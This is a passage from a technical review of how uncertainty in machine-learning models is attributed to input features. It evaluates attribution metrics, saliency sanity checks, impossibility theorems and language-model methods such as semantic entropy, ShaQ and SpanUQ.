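| Relative rank improvement (higher) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine (higher) | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank (higher) | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling scored 0.964 on one repeatability metric, cosine similarity, but 0.005 on the other, rank correlation, so a second run put the features in an unrelated order. Cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers of similar size. For example, the scores (5, 4, 6) and (6, 5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a rank correlation of −0.5. The complexity metric supports this explanation. Shapley sampling scored 2.378 out of a maximum of 2.398 for 11 features, which means it gave all the features nearly equal scores.

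These results apply only to Shapley sampling within the covariance scheme. In tests by Iversen and colleagues, Shapley values applied directly to a variance output were usually the best method for tabular data.

Feature flipping barely distinguished integrated gradients from an almost random order of features, which scored 1.219, only 9% worse. If the curve starts at 1, an area above 1 means that replacing features raised the uncertainty on average. Bley and colleagues had reported a much better 0.489 for relevance propagation with Monte Carlo dropout on wine data. Their networks were larger, but they also tested only the 100 most uncertain cases, while Schiller and colleagues chose cases at random. Replacing the features of an unusually uncertain case with ordinary values tends to lower its uncertainty whatever the order, so testing only the most uncertain cases probably improves every method's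 score.

### What happens when a feature becomes abnormal

For relative rank improvement on Wine Quality, the researchers set one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean. The metric is

(rank before − rank after) / rank before

A rise from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and a fall from first to fourth scores −3. If an abnormal feature always moved to first place, the average over the 11 features would be 0.725, so the gradient methods and relevance propagation came close to the maximum. If it always moved to last place, the average would be −2.02, almost exactly LIME's score. A result this regular is unlikely to be sampling error, and Schiller and colleagues do not explain it.

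The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the metric cannot distinguish a method that detects abnormal values from one that multiplies by large ones. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so the variance across members includes the square of that value. If the features are standardised, moving one from 1 to 4 multiplies its score by 16, even if the members' gradients stay the same. This is correct in a linear ensemble, where the feature's contribution to the variance grows by the same factor.

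On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image. The average score was negative for every method, from −0.14 to −0.44. The researchers suggest that the attributions or the metric may be at fault, perhaps because of how they altered the images. A negative average does not prove that most patches fell in the ranking, because one fall from first to fourth place cancels four rises from fourth to first.

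### An attribution compared with its own approximation

The second conveyance metric calculates how much each feature's attribution should vary when dropout switches off units. If a_j is the activation of unit j, J_ij is the rate at which feature i's attribution changes with that activation, and p is the dropout probability, the approximate score is

u_i = p(1 − p) Σ_j J_ij² a_j²

The metric then compares these scores with those from actual dropout runs. Both sets of scores start from the same attribution method, so a high similarity shows that the attributions respond almost linearly to dropout, not that they identify the right features. If an attribution method always gave bright pixels higher scores, its approximation would too.

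This also helps explain the apparent advantage of dropconnect. On Wine Quality, it raised the cosine similarity from 0.711 to 0.993 for gradient × input and from 0.916 to 0.994 for integrated gradients. The researchers applied dropout to all the linear layers but, to save computation, applied dropconnect only to the last one. A regression network's output and gradients are both linear in the last layer's weights, so for these two methods the approximation is exact apart from sampling error, and a score near 1 is almost guaranteed.

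Dropconnect also improved feature flipping scores, from 1.119 to 0.891 for integrated gradients on Wine Quality and from 0.749 to 0.503 on MNIST. But changing the source of randomness changes the uncertainty to be explained, so these scores do not show that the same uncertainty was explained better.

### Can the metrics themselves be trusted?

Schiller and colleagues checked their metrics in several ways. Agreement between methods is high if different attribution methods score well on the same samples under a given metric. It does not measure whether the methods identify the same features. Stability of the ranking is high if a metric ranks the methods in the same order for most samples. Both are rank correlations, and each cell gives the value for Wine Quality, then MNIST.

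| Metric | Agreement between methods | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.821, 0.036 | 0.845, 0.261 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.076, 0.213 | 0.646, 0.328 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.168, 0.647 | 0.762, 0.527 |
| Relative input stability | 0.074, 0.399 | 0.136, 0.280 |
| Complexity | 0.279, 0.656 | 0.766, 0.553 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.293, 0.503 | 0.618, 0.025 |
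| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.021, 0.048 | 0.787, 0.787 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | 0.064, 0.410 | 0.862, 0.847 |

Agreement was below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 cases. The researchers do not regard this as a failure, because different methods may capture different aspects of a model. High agreement is not necessarily good either. Feature flipping reached 0.821 on Wine Quality even though two of the five methods ordered the features almost at random, so its score may depend more on the sample than on the explanation.

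The conveyance similarity metrics ranked the methods most consistently across the two datasets, but this doesn't show that they measure what users need. Relative input stability was erratic, and a few extreme samples determined its average. It also rated Shapley sampling best on Wine Quality, perhaps because that method's scores are always nearly equal and so change little.

The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on Wine Quality. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics provide complementary information about conveyance, but the result is equally consistent with one of them not measuring conveyance at all.

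The researchers did not develop any of the attribution methods they tested, which makes this comparison more independent than most in the field. But it covers only variants of one scheme, whose scores cannot be negative, so it cannot show whether a method can identify features that make a model more certain. It also leaves out CLUE, UA-Backprop and Shapley values of the entropy. The researchers describe their experiments on two small datasets as illustrations and do not claim that the results generalise.

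### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Explanations of predictions have been tested for longer than explanations of uncertainty, and some of the problems found apply to both. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained image networks with maps from networks with randomized weights. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same under either change cannot explain what the network learned.

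Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores changed as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of the object remained visible. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero, so multiplying by the input leaves only the digit.

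This is a reason to be cautious about uncertainty maps of digits, which researchers have often judged by eye. This applies especially to diagonal covariance scores because they have no signs, and in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it was the signs that revealed the network had changed. One could run the same check on uncertainty by comparing the maps of a trained and an untrained ensemble, but Schiller and colleagues do not include it in their eight metrics.

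More recent results show that the measure of similarity matters here too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on a network for medical images, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after complete randomisation. But its rank correlation became negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of image patches fell to 0.109, about the level expected by chance. The maps of two other methods also kept a cosine similarity near 1, so the study treats those methods' good results in perturbation tests with caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the maps of one variant of relevance propagation hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

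*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation check depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A method may therefore fail the check on pictures of single objects because there is nothing else to highlight.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

Passing such checks does not guarantee that a score answers the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and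 Shapley values have both properties. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user who relies on such scores alone to infer how the output responds to a change in a feature near the input is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input, with offsetting differences elsewhere that make their scores equal. The proof does not directly cover entropy, which has a maximum, but the same construction works in a simple case. Suppose two models each take one feature x, with a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1. The first model's logit is 0.5x. The second model's logit rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1 and to 0 at x = 1.5.

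| Model | Entropy at x = 0 | Entropy at x = 1 | Score of x | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.693 | 0.663 | −0.030 | Lowers the entropy |
| Second | 0.693 | 0.663 | −0.030 | Raises the entropy |

The plain gradient distinguishes these models because it depends only on the model's behavior near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. These experiments concerned predictions, so how often uncertainty attributions fail in this way has yet to be measured.

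Correlated features cause a further conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on different features. If x1 and x2 are copies, one network may use x1 and another x2. A faithful ranking must then change between the networks, so it can't be stable. In the earlier ensemble with outputs 2x1 and 2x2, each feature's diagonal score at (1, 1) is 1, even though the members agree on every input in the data.

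Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher blood glucose value would make a diagnosis more certain, one can run the model with a range of glucose values and record the entropy, without dividing credit among the features. The values still have to be plausible for that patient. Otherwise the model may be responding to an unfamiliar input, a problem that also occurs in feature flipping.

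## If a prediction is uncertain, can the explanation of that prediction be trusted?

An uncertainty attribution explains why a model is unsure of its output. Other methods measure how uncertain an explanation is, for example by giving each feature's score a margin of error. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of research.

In the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, the square root of a feature's diagonal score is a margin of error for that feature's attribution. The same matrix also explains the variance of the prediction, provided that the attribution method is linear and conserves each ensemble member's output. But a feature's margin of error can be large even when the prediction is certain, as in the earlier ensemble whose members' disagreements cancelled out.

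Variation from the explainer's sampling has nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. In the two-feature model at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, the Shapley value of x1 for the entropy is −0.070, the average of −0.328 and +0.188 over the two possible orders. An estimate from one random order gives one of those two numbers, so even its sign is random. The standard error falls from 0.258 with one order to 0.026 with 100, while the entropy of the prediction stays at 0.663 nats.

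*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) measures uncertainty of this second kind. Schwab and Karlen train a separate network, the explainer, to predict how much another model's error would rise without each feature. They train several explainers on different resamples of the data, and use the median score as the explanation and the spread as its confidence interval. The explained model never changes, so the interval reflects only variation among the explainers. The interval's width correlated strongly with the accuracy of the scores on new data.

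*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) narrows such intervals by choosing more informative variations of the input. A narrow interval means that further sampling would hardly change the scores, but the interval can be narrow even when the input is unlike the model's training data and the prediction is little better than a guess.

### Do explanations become unstable where the model is uncertain?

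Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added noise to inputs and checked whether the features kept their order of importance. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, including a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout. As the noise increased, epistemic uncertainty usually rose and the explanations became less stable. The same happened with photographs of tomato leaves, where the rank correlation between uncertainty and stability across seven noise levels was −1. These correlations are weak evidence because they compare averages at each noise level, and any two measures that steadily worsen with noise would correlate this way.

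A better test compares different inputs at the same noise level. The researchers sorted test cases by the epistemic uncertainty of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and drew 50 from each of the low, medium and high thirds. They explained the predictions with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. On all three datasets in this test, explanations were most stable in the low group and much less stable in the high group.

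They also tried withholding explanations for the most uncertain inputs. They counted an explanation as stable if its ranking correlated at 0.7 or higher with the ranking for the clean input. The first column of figures below is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Stable among all explanations | Stable after withholding half | Stable explanations retained |
|---|---|---|---|
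| Wine Quality | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The method works well on Dry Bean and Rice but poorly on wine, where the model is about equally unsure of most inputs. For the neural network, explained with LIME, withholding half the explanations raised the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.69 on Dry Bean and from 0.75 to 0.81 on Rice, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.73 on wine. Part of the improvement may come from filtering out the noisiest inputs, because the test mixes noise levels and measures uncertainty on the noisy inputs. LIME's own sampling also adds instability that cannot be predicted from the network's uncertainty.

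Mikriukov and colleagues also propose using a slower, more thorough explanation method for uncertain inputs, but the results on withholding do not show that such a method would do better on those inputs. If the model relies on different features on either side of a boundary, a faithful explanation has to change when the input crosses it, and more computation will not make the explanation stable.

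The researchers conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful as well as less stable. Their main evidence is that replacing the top-ranked features with typical values changed the model's log-odds less when epistemic uncertainty was high. But the change could be smaller even if every explanation were perfect. In the two-feature model, x1 contributes exactly x1 to the logit. Setting x1 to zero changes the logit by 3 at (3, 2) and by only 0.3 at (0.3, 0.2), though both attributions are exact. A fairer test would compare the top-ranked features with randomly chosen features of the same input.

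### Choosing an explanation by the kind of uncertainty

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule with three outcomes:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, show no explanation of the prediction. Tell the user that the model lacks training on such cases.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, which here means the nearest training example of another class.
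3. If both are low, show SHAP scores.

When classes overlap, a small change to the input can alter the decision. A counterfactual is then close to the input, while SHAP scores may change from one point to the next.

They tested this on ten small tabular datasets, with a classifier that predicts the majority class among an input's seven nearest training examples. For counterfactuals, they measured the distance to the input. For SHAP, they made 30 small changes to each input and took the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input. They correlated both measures with aleatoric uncertainty, which they estimated in several ways. The table shows the rank correlations for three of these estimates, averaged over the ten datasets.

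| Estimate of aleatoric uncertainty | Distance to the counterfactual | Instability of SHAP, all cases | Instability of SHAP, without the 30% highest in epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the nearest neighbours | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| From distances to class centres | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| From the entropies of a random forest | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The correlations have the signs the researchers predicted, but only those for the nearest-neighbour estimate are strong. Its correlation of −0.69 is partly built in, because the estimate uses the same number of neighbours as the classifier. If any of the seven neighbours belongs to another class, the counterfactual is among them and must be close, whereas if all seven agree, it must be farther away than any of them. A close counterfactual may also be unstable, since a slightly different input might have a different nearest example.

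The evidence for withholding explanations is thinner. Zhu and colleagues do not correlate epistemic uncertainty with the quality of explanations. When they left out the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the SHAP correlation strengthened considerably for the first estimate. With the entropy estimate, the standard one for ensembles, the correlation fell on five datasets and rose on four. Otherwise they show single examples, such as the handwritten digit for which a network had the highest epistemic uncertainty. Its counterfactual made no sense, but the most extreme case in a test set is little help in deciding where to set the threshold.

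### A distribution of maps

One can show which parts of an unstable explanation are stable instead of withholding it. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) sample many settings of a network's weights and make an attribution map for each. For linear methods such as plain gradients, the average of these maps equals the map of the average output. The average can hide that the sampled networks use different features, so they also group similar maps. They found seven groups for one picture of trousers.

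*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) summarises the maps with percentiles for each pixel. A pixel with a positive score in the 5th-percentile map has a positive score in 95% of the maps. The 95th-percentile map also includes pixels that only a few of the sampled networks rely on.

Bykov and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where only the digit should matter. With an ensemble of 100 networks, the digit received 99.99% of the positive score in the 5th-percentile map, 94% in the average map and 77% in the 95th-percentile map. Almost everything the 5th-percentile map highlights is part of the digit, but it misses much of the digit. The result depends on how the weights are sampled. When the researchers sampled them around a single trained network with a Laplace approximation, the 5th-percentile map placed only 78% of the positive score on the digit,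 compared with 85% for the average map.

On images of lung tissue, the 99th percentile map was better at locating the cancer cells that pathologists had marked (AUROC 0.72) than an ordinary map (0.65) or the 1st percentile map (0.60). The researchers suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the worse error, and low ones for finding the tissue most likely to be cancerous.

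The maps can agree even when the decision is unsound. In one collection of photographs, many pictures of horses carry a watermark, and networks learn to recognise horses by it. The watermark had a high score even in the 5th-percentile map. We can therefore trust the explanation, which correctly identifies a bad reason for the decision.

### Confidence sets for the explanation of an unknown model

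Someone who uses a model to learn about the world needs more than a faithful description of one network. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct a set of scores that should contain, with 95% probability, the explanation of the best possible model. That model is unknown, and they offer three ways to allow for this:

- The frequentist method considers every model whose training loss is close to the lowest achievable, and finds the smallest and largest score that any of them gives a feature.
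- The Bayesian method draws models from the distribution of weights given the data, explains each one and takes percentiles of the scores.
- The conformal method draws models from the distribution assumed before seeing the data. It uses each to generate artificial labels, trains a new model on them and records how far the new model's explanation is from the known true one. The margin is the size that about 95% of these errors stay within.

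The methods were tested on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The naive method in the table fits many models and takes the range of their explanations.

| Method | Intervals that contain the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The naive intervals are narrow because the fitted models resemble one another, and they miss the true value half the time because the models share the same errors. In an example where only one of the two correlated features mattered, the fitted models consistently gave it too little importance. The members of an ensemble may therefore agree on an explanation that is wrong.

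The better methods rely on assumptions. When the researchers gave the Bayesian method a wrong prior mean, its coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal method still reached 99%. The researchers acknowledge that a meaningful prior is hard to choose for neural networks. The conformal intervals became negligibly narrow on handwritten digits with 10,000 training examples, but on a protein dataset the intervals were too wide to rank the features.

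### Why this class and not another?

An explanation may also depend on which alternative the user has in mind. A dog's snout might distinguish it from a cat but not from a similar breed. In *VOICE* (2024), Prabhushankar and AlRegib keep the network and the image fixed and make one map for each alternative class with a probability above 0.00001. Each map highlights what separates the predicted class from that alternative. They measure the explanation's uncertainty by the variance of each pixel across the maps.

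The explanation is suspect if this variance is high in the region that the ordinary map highlights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured how much the high-variance region overlapped the highlighted one for 500 photographs, six networks and four explanation methods. The overlap was larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and method. For the network VGG-16 and the method Grad-CAM, it averaged 0.52 for wrong predictions and 0.39 for correct ones. Both exceptions involved the Swin Transformer, the most accurate of the six networks. The researchers attribute one of them to enlarging a coarse map, and that exception disappeared when they counted only the strongest pixels.

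These averages do not show whether the overlap identifies individual errors better than entropy does. When a prediction is uncertain, more classes are above the probability threshold, so overlap and entropy may partly reflect the same thing.

### Should we explain the prediction or the uncertainty?

Antorán and colleagues propose explaining the prediction when the model is certain and explaining the uncertainty when it is not, partly because ordinary attributions are hard to use when several classes have similar probabilities. Ley and colleagues propose explaining the uncertainty first and the prediction afterwards.

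We can test the rule on the earlier ensemble, whose members multiply x1 by 1.1 and 0.9. The scores are contributions to each member's logit.

| Input (x1, x2) | Average probability of class A | Scores of x1 | Scores of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1.5 | 0.62 | 2.2 and 1.8 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| 40, −39.5 | 0.51 | 44 and 36 | −39.5 and −39.5 |
| 40, −20 | almost 1 | 44 and 36 | −20 and −20 |

The rule works for the second input. The members disagree about which feature outweighs the other, so any explanation of why the ensemble chose A would be wrong for one of them. But for the first input, the rule would set aside a good explanation. In both members, x1 favours A and x2 favours B almost as strongly, so the explanation shows the user why the case is uncertain. High aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a weaker reason than high epistemic uncertainty to distrust an attribution.

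A confident prediction can also have an unreliable explanation. When two features are copies, as in an earlier example, two networks can confidently predict the same class while one's explanation attributes the prediction entirely to x1 and the other's entirely to x2. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores how well several models' explanations of an input agree. Where the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% where the score was below 0.5. Before showing an explanation of a confident prediction as the reason for a decision, a developer should compare it with those of other accurate models.

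### When the model is confidently wrong

The third input in the table is far outside the training range, yet both members are almost certain of class A. Even if A is wrong, we would still explain the prediction under the rule, and the low epistemic uncertainty would give no reason to withhold the explanation. The members also rank the features in the same order, so the explanation looks stable. VOICE would have few or no alternative classes to compare, because almost all the probability belongs to one class.

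Explaining the uncertainty would not help either, since there is hardly any to explain. The ordinary attribution is more useful because it shows that the decision depends on x1, and a user who looks up x1 will find a value of 40, although the training data go no higher than 3. Likewise, if a photograph of a car carried the watermark from the horse pictures and the network confidently classified it as a horse, a map highlighting the watermark could expose the error.

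This depends on someone looking at the explanation of a confident decision and knowing enough to find it odd. A developer can reduce that dependence by checking every input against the training data, however confident the network is. A range check would catch x1 = 40, but the watermark would pass any check against the training data because it is common there.

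## Can the doubts of a language model be traced to its prompt?

Watson and colleagues also tested their Shapley values on text. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and divided the entropy of each prediction among the review's words. For one uncertain prediction, much of the entropy came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained." For another, it came from phrases such as "laughing and crying" and "liar liar".

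The first sentence resembles the earlier input with two conflicting features. "Not Great Cinema" favours a negative label and "most entertained" a positive one, so removing either phrase would probably make the classifier more certain. "Liar liar" may have a different cause. If it refers to the 1997 comedy *Liar Liar*, which a human reader would recognise, the uncertainty comes from the model's failure to identify the title rather than from mixed feelings in the review. The researchers present the two reviews as illustrations and did not measure how often the highlighted words actually cause the uncertainty.

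Text also makes it harder to define a baseline. If we delete "not" from the first sentence, it calls the film great cinema. The score for "not" is then based on a comparison with a review that makes the opposite claim, although removing a feature should favor neither claim.

### Uncertain wording and uncertain meaning

A sentiment classifier chooses between two classes, but a large language model writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities can be spread over several wordings even when one answer is almost certain. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09 nats, although all ten answers mean the same thing.

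Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. The ten answers about Paris form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero.

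A question can have several correct answers with different meanings. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, to name a president. Its most probable first name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. It was highly confident about the future of the universe, because it had learned only one hypothesis. Semantic entropy would still count the variety of presidents as uncertainty, because it treats "Barack Obama" and "Abraham Lincoln" as different answers.

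Like the evidential classifiers described earlier, the method that Ma and colleagues propose treats logits as amounts of evidence. Logits of 30 and 28 would then count as stronger evidence than logits of 20 and 18. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for both pairs. Ma and colleagues rewrite this loss to include a term that limits the size of the logits, but the loss still does not change when all the logits rise by the same amount, so the other terms must cancel that term's effect. It is therefore unclear why the size of the logits should measure how much the model has learned.

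### Clarifying a phrase instead of removing it

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, avoid the problem of deleted words by clarifying ambiguous phrases. Their method, ShaQ, uses language models in four roles:

1. The first marks the ambiguous phrases in the prompt, which the paper calls spans.
2. The second writes three possible clarifications of each span.
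3. The third answers the prompt five times under every combination of clarifications.
4. The fourth groups all the answers by meaning.

The payoff of a set of spans A is the average fall in entropy when we clarify them:

v(A) = H(Y | x) − average of H(Y | x, c_A)

Here x is the prompt, Y is the answer, and c_A is one combination of clarifications for the spans in A. Each span's score is its Shapley value in this game, and the scores add up to the fall in entropy when we clarify every span.

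In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the user asks whether he went there to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution. One of the four combinations then gives yes, so the entropy is 0.562 nats. Clarifying the man lowers it by 0.216 on average, to 0.347, and then clarifying the bank removes the rest. The reverse order gives the same two falls, so each span receives their average, 0.281. A simpler leave-one-out score would count only the fall from clarifying a span last. Each span would then receive 0.347, for a total of 0.693, which exceeds the original entropy.

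ShaQ calculates H(Y | x) by pooling the model's answers to the clarified versions of the prompt, without using its answers to the original. This guarantees that no span has a negative score. It also allows ShaQ to detect ambiguity that doesn't show up in the model's answers to the original prompt. If the model always treats the man in that prompt as a customer at a financial institution, it answers yes every time and the entropy of its answers is zero, but ShaQ still gives 0.562 nats. The scores therefore measure how much the answer depends on what the user meant, which can differ from how uncertain the model's output is.

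The pooling gives every clarification the same weight, however unlikely. If the robber and the riverbank each had a probability of only 1%, the entropy would be 0.098 nats instead of 0.562. ShaQ also clarifies each span independently, so it includes the unlikely combination of a robber on a riverbank. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work filter out inconsistent combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of spans. With three clarifications per span and five answers per combination, two spans require 45 answers and four require 405.

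### How well does ShaQ detect ambiguity?

The researchers tested whether ShaQ's total score separates ambiguous prompts from clear ones on two datasets, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some of which have several interpretations with different answers. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used 150 of these pairs, half of them ambiguous, meaning that the answer depends on how one reads the sentences.

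The closest competitor is input clarification ensembling (ICE), which Hou and colleagues published in 2024. It clarifies the prompt as a whole and calculates a single ambiguity score. The "ensemble" in the table is one frozen model with different examples in its prompt. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AmbigQA, with GPT-4 | AmbiEnt, with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
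| ShaQ, sum of the span scores | 0.658 | 0.777 |
| ShaQ, largest span score | 0.642 | 0.778 |
| ICE | 0.607 | 0.554 |
| Ensemble with varied examples | 0.603 | 0.590 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.572 | 0.576 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | 0.504 | 0.490 |

With 150 pairs, an AUROC of 0.78 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the lead on AmbiEnt is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead on AmbigQA is smaller and depends on the model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 mini for answering and grouping, ICE scored higher than ShaQ, 0.646 to 0.636, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ShaQ led by 0.648 to 0.617.

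These results do not test whether ShaQ divides the ambiguity correctly among the spans. The Shapley values add up to the same total however it is divided, so any division with that total would give the same AUROC in the first row. Neither dataset has correct scores for individual spans, so any evidence about the division is indirect.

In one indirect test, a language model played the user and rewrote ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. It saw either ShaQ's span scores or a single uncertainty score from another method. With ShaQ, the average entropy of the answers fell from 0.375 to 0.337, and the model changed 5.5 words on average. With semantic entropy, the answer entropy fell to 0.342, and the model changed 6.5 words. With ICE, the answer entropy rose to 0.439. ShaQ's advantage over semantic entropy is small, and it may come from the list of ambiguous spans rather than their scores. Showing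 the simulated user the list without the scores would test this.

Lee and colleagues also applied ShaQ to staged medical interviews. In one, the patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", and ShaQ marked the phrase as ambiguous. The doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. A user would want ShaQ to mark phrases like this for clarification, but the researchers selected the examples and did not count how often it marked phrases that needed no clarification.

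### Is ambiguity the same as aleatoric uncertainty?

ShaQ splits the entropy into the part that clarification removes and the part that remains. Lee and colleagues treat the first part, which measures disagreement between clarifications, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The split for ensembles has the same form, but disagreement between ensemble members represents epistemic uncertainty.

Ambiguity is only one source of aleatoric uncertainty. Xia and colleagues also include cases where several responses are valid. A request to name a president may contain no ambiguous phrase, and ShaQ would then score it zero, even though the request would still have many right answers after more training. A question about the result of a fair coin toss could also score zero, although more training would not help the model predict the result. A low ShaQ score therefore does not mean that the remaining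 uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

A high score can also mislead, because ShaQ estimates the entropies from few answers. Suppose a prompt has one span with three clarifications, and the model has learned nothing about the subject, so it generates a different made-up answer each time, whatever the clarification. The five answers to each clarification have an entropy of log 5, or 1.61 nats, and the 15 pooled answers have an entropy of log 15, or 2.71. ShaQ attributes the difference of 1.10 nats to the span, the highest score possible with three clarifications, even though the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

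The 1.61 nats that remain after clarification are a warning sign in this case. If a model still gives conflicting answers to a fully clarified question, its user should be wary of rewording the prompt based on the span scores. Sampling more answers per clarification would reduce the error but require more computation.

### Which claim in the answer is uncertain?

Other methods locate the uncertainty in the answer instead of the prompt. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The right year is 1903. One score for the whole answer would mix the correct claims with the wrong one. SpanUQ gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81, so a user would know to check the year.

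SpanUQ is a small network that reads the internal states of a language model as it produces an answer. To create training data, the researchers sampled 20 further answers to each prompt and had another language model judge whether each one supported or contradicted each claim in the original answer. The target score for a claim is

u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

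If two answers support the year, six contradict it and 12 do not mention it, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. After training, SpanUQ estimates this score without the additional answers, so it is 10 to 20 times faster than methods based on sampling.

For the language model Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ achieved an AUROC of 0.939 in identifying claims with a score of at least 0.5. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, reached 0.808, and token entropy reached 0.603. This comparison favours SpanUQ because the researchers trained it on scores of the same kind. A fairer test used 2,000 claims that five people had judged right or wrong, of which 18.6% were wrong. Discarding the 20% of claims with the highest SpanUQ scores lowered the error rate to 10.5%, compared with 15.2% for token entropy and 16.1% for SelfCheckGPT.

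Discarding more claims helped less. With only 40% of the claims left, 6.3% of those were wrong. Some errors probably recur in nearly every sampled answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot detect these. Conversely, 22.3% of the claims with high uncertainty were correct. Unlike ShaQ, which needs only the answers, SpanUQ also needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell online access to a model usually do not provide.

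A claim's uncertainty score does not show why the claim is uncertain. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. If a user asks when she won "the Nobel Prize", half the sampled answers might give 1903 and half 1911. An answer of 1903 would then have an uncertainty of about 0.5, although it is correct. SpanUQ would flag the year, while ShaQ could trace the uncertainty to the phrase "the Nobel Prize" in the question. One could combine the two by using ShaQ to explain the uncertainty of a single claim instead of the whole answer.

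### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Researchers have also looked inside language models for the parts that control their certainty. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which change the entropy of the next-token distribution with little effect on which token is most probable. They found these neurons in several models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

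Entropy neurons work through the model's last two steps. The first, layer normalisation, rescales the internal state to a standard size, and the second converts the result into logits. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the state in a direction that hardly affects the logits. This makes the state larger, so normalisation shrinks all of it, including the part that determines the logits.

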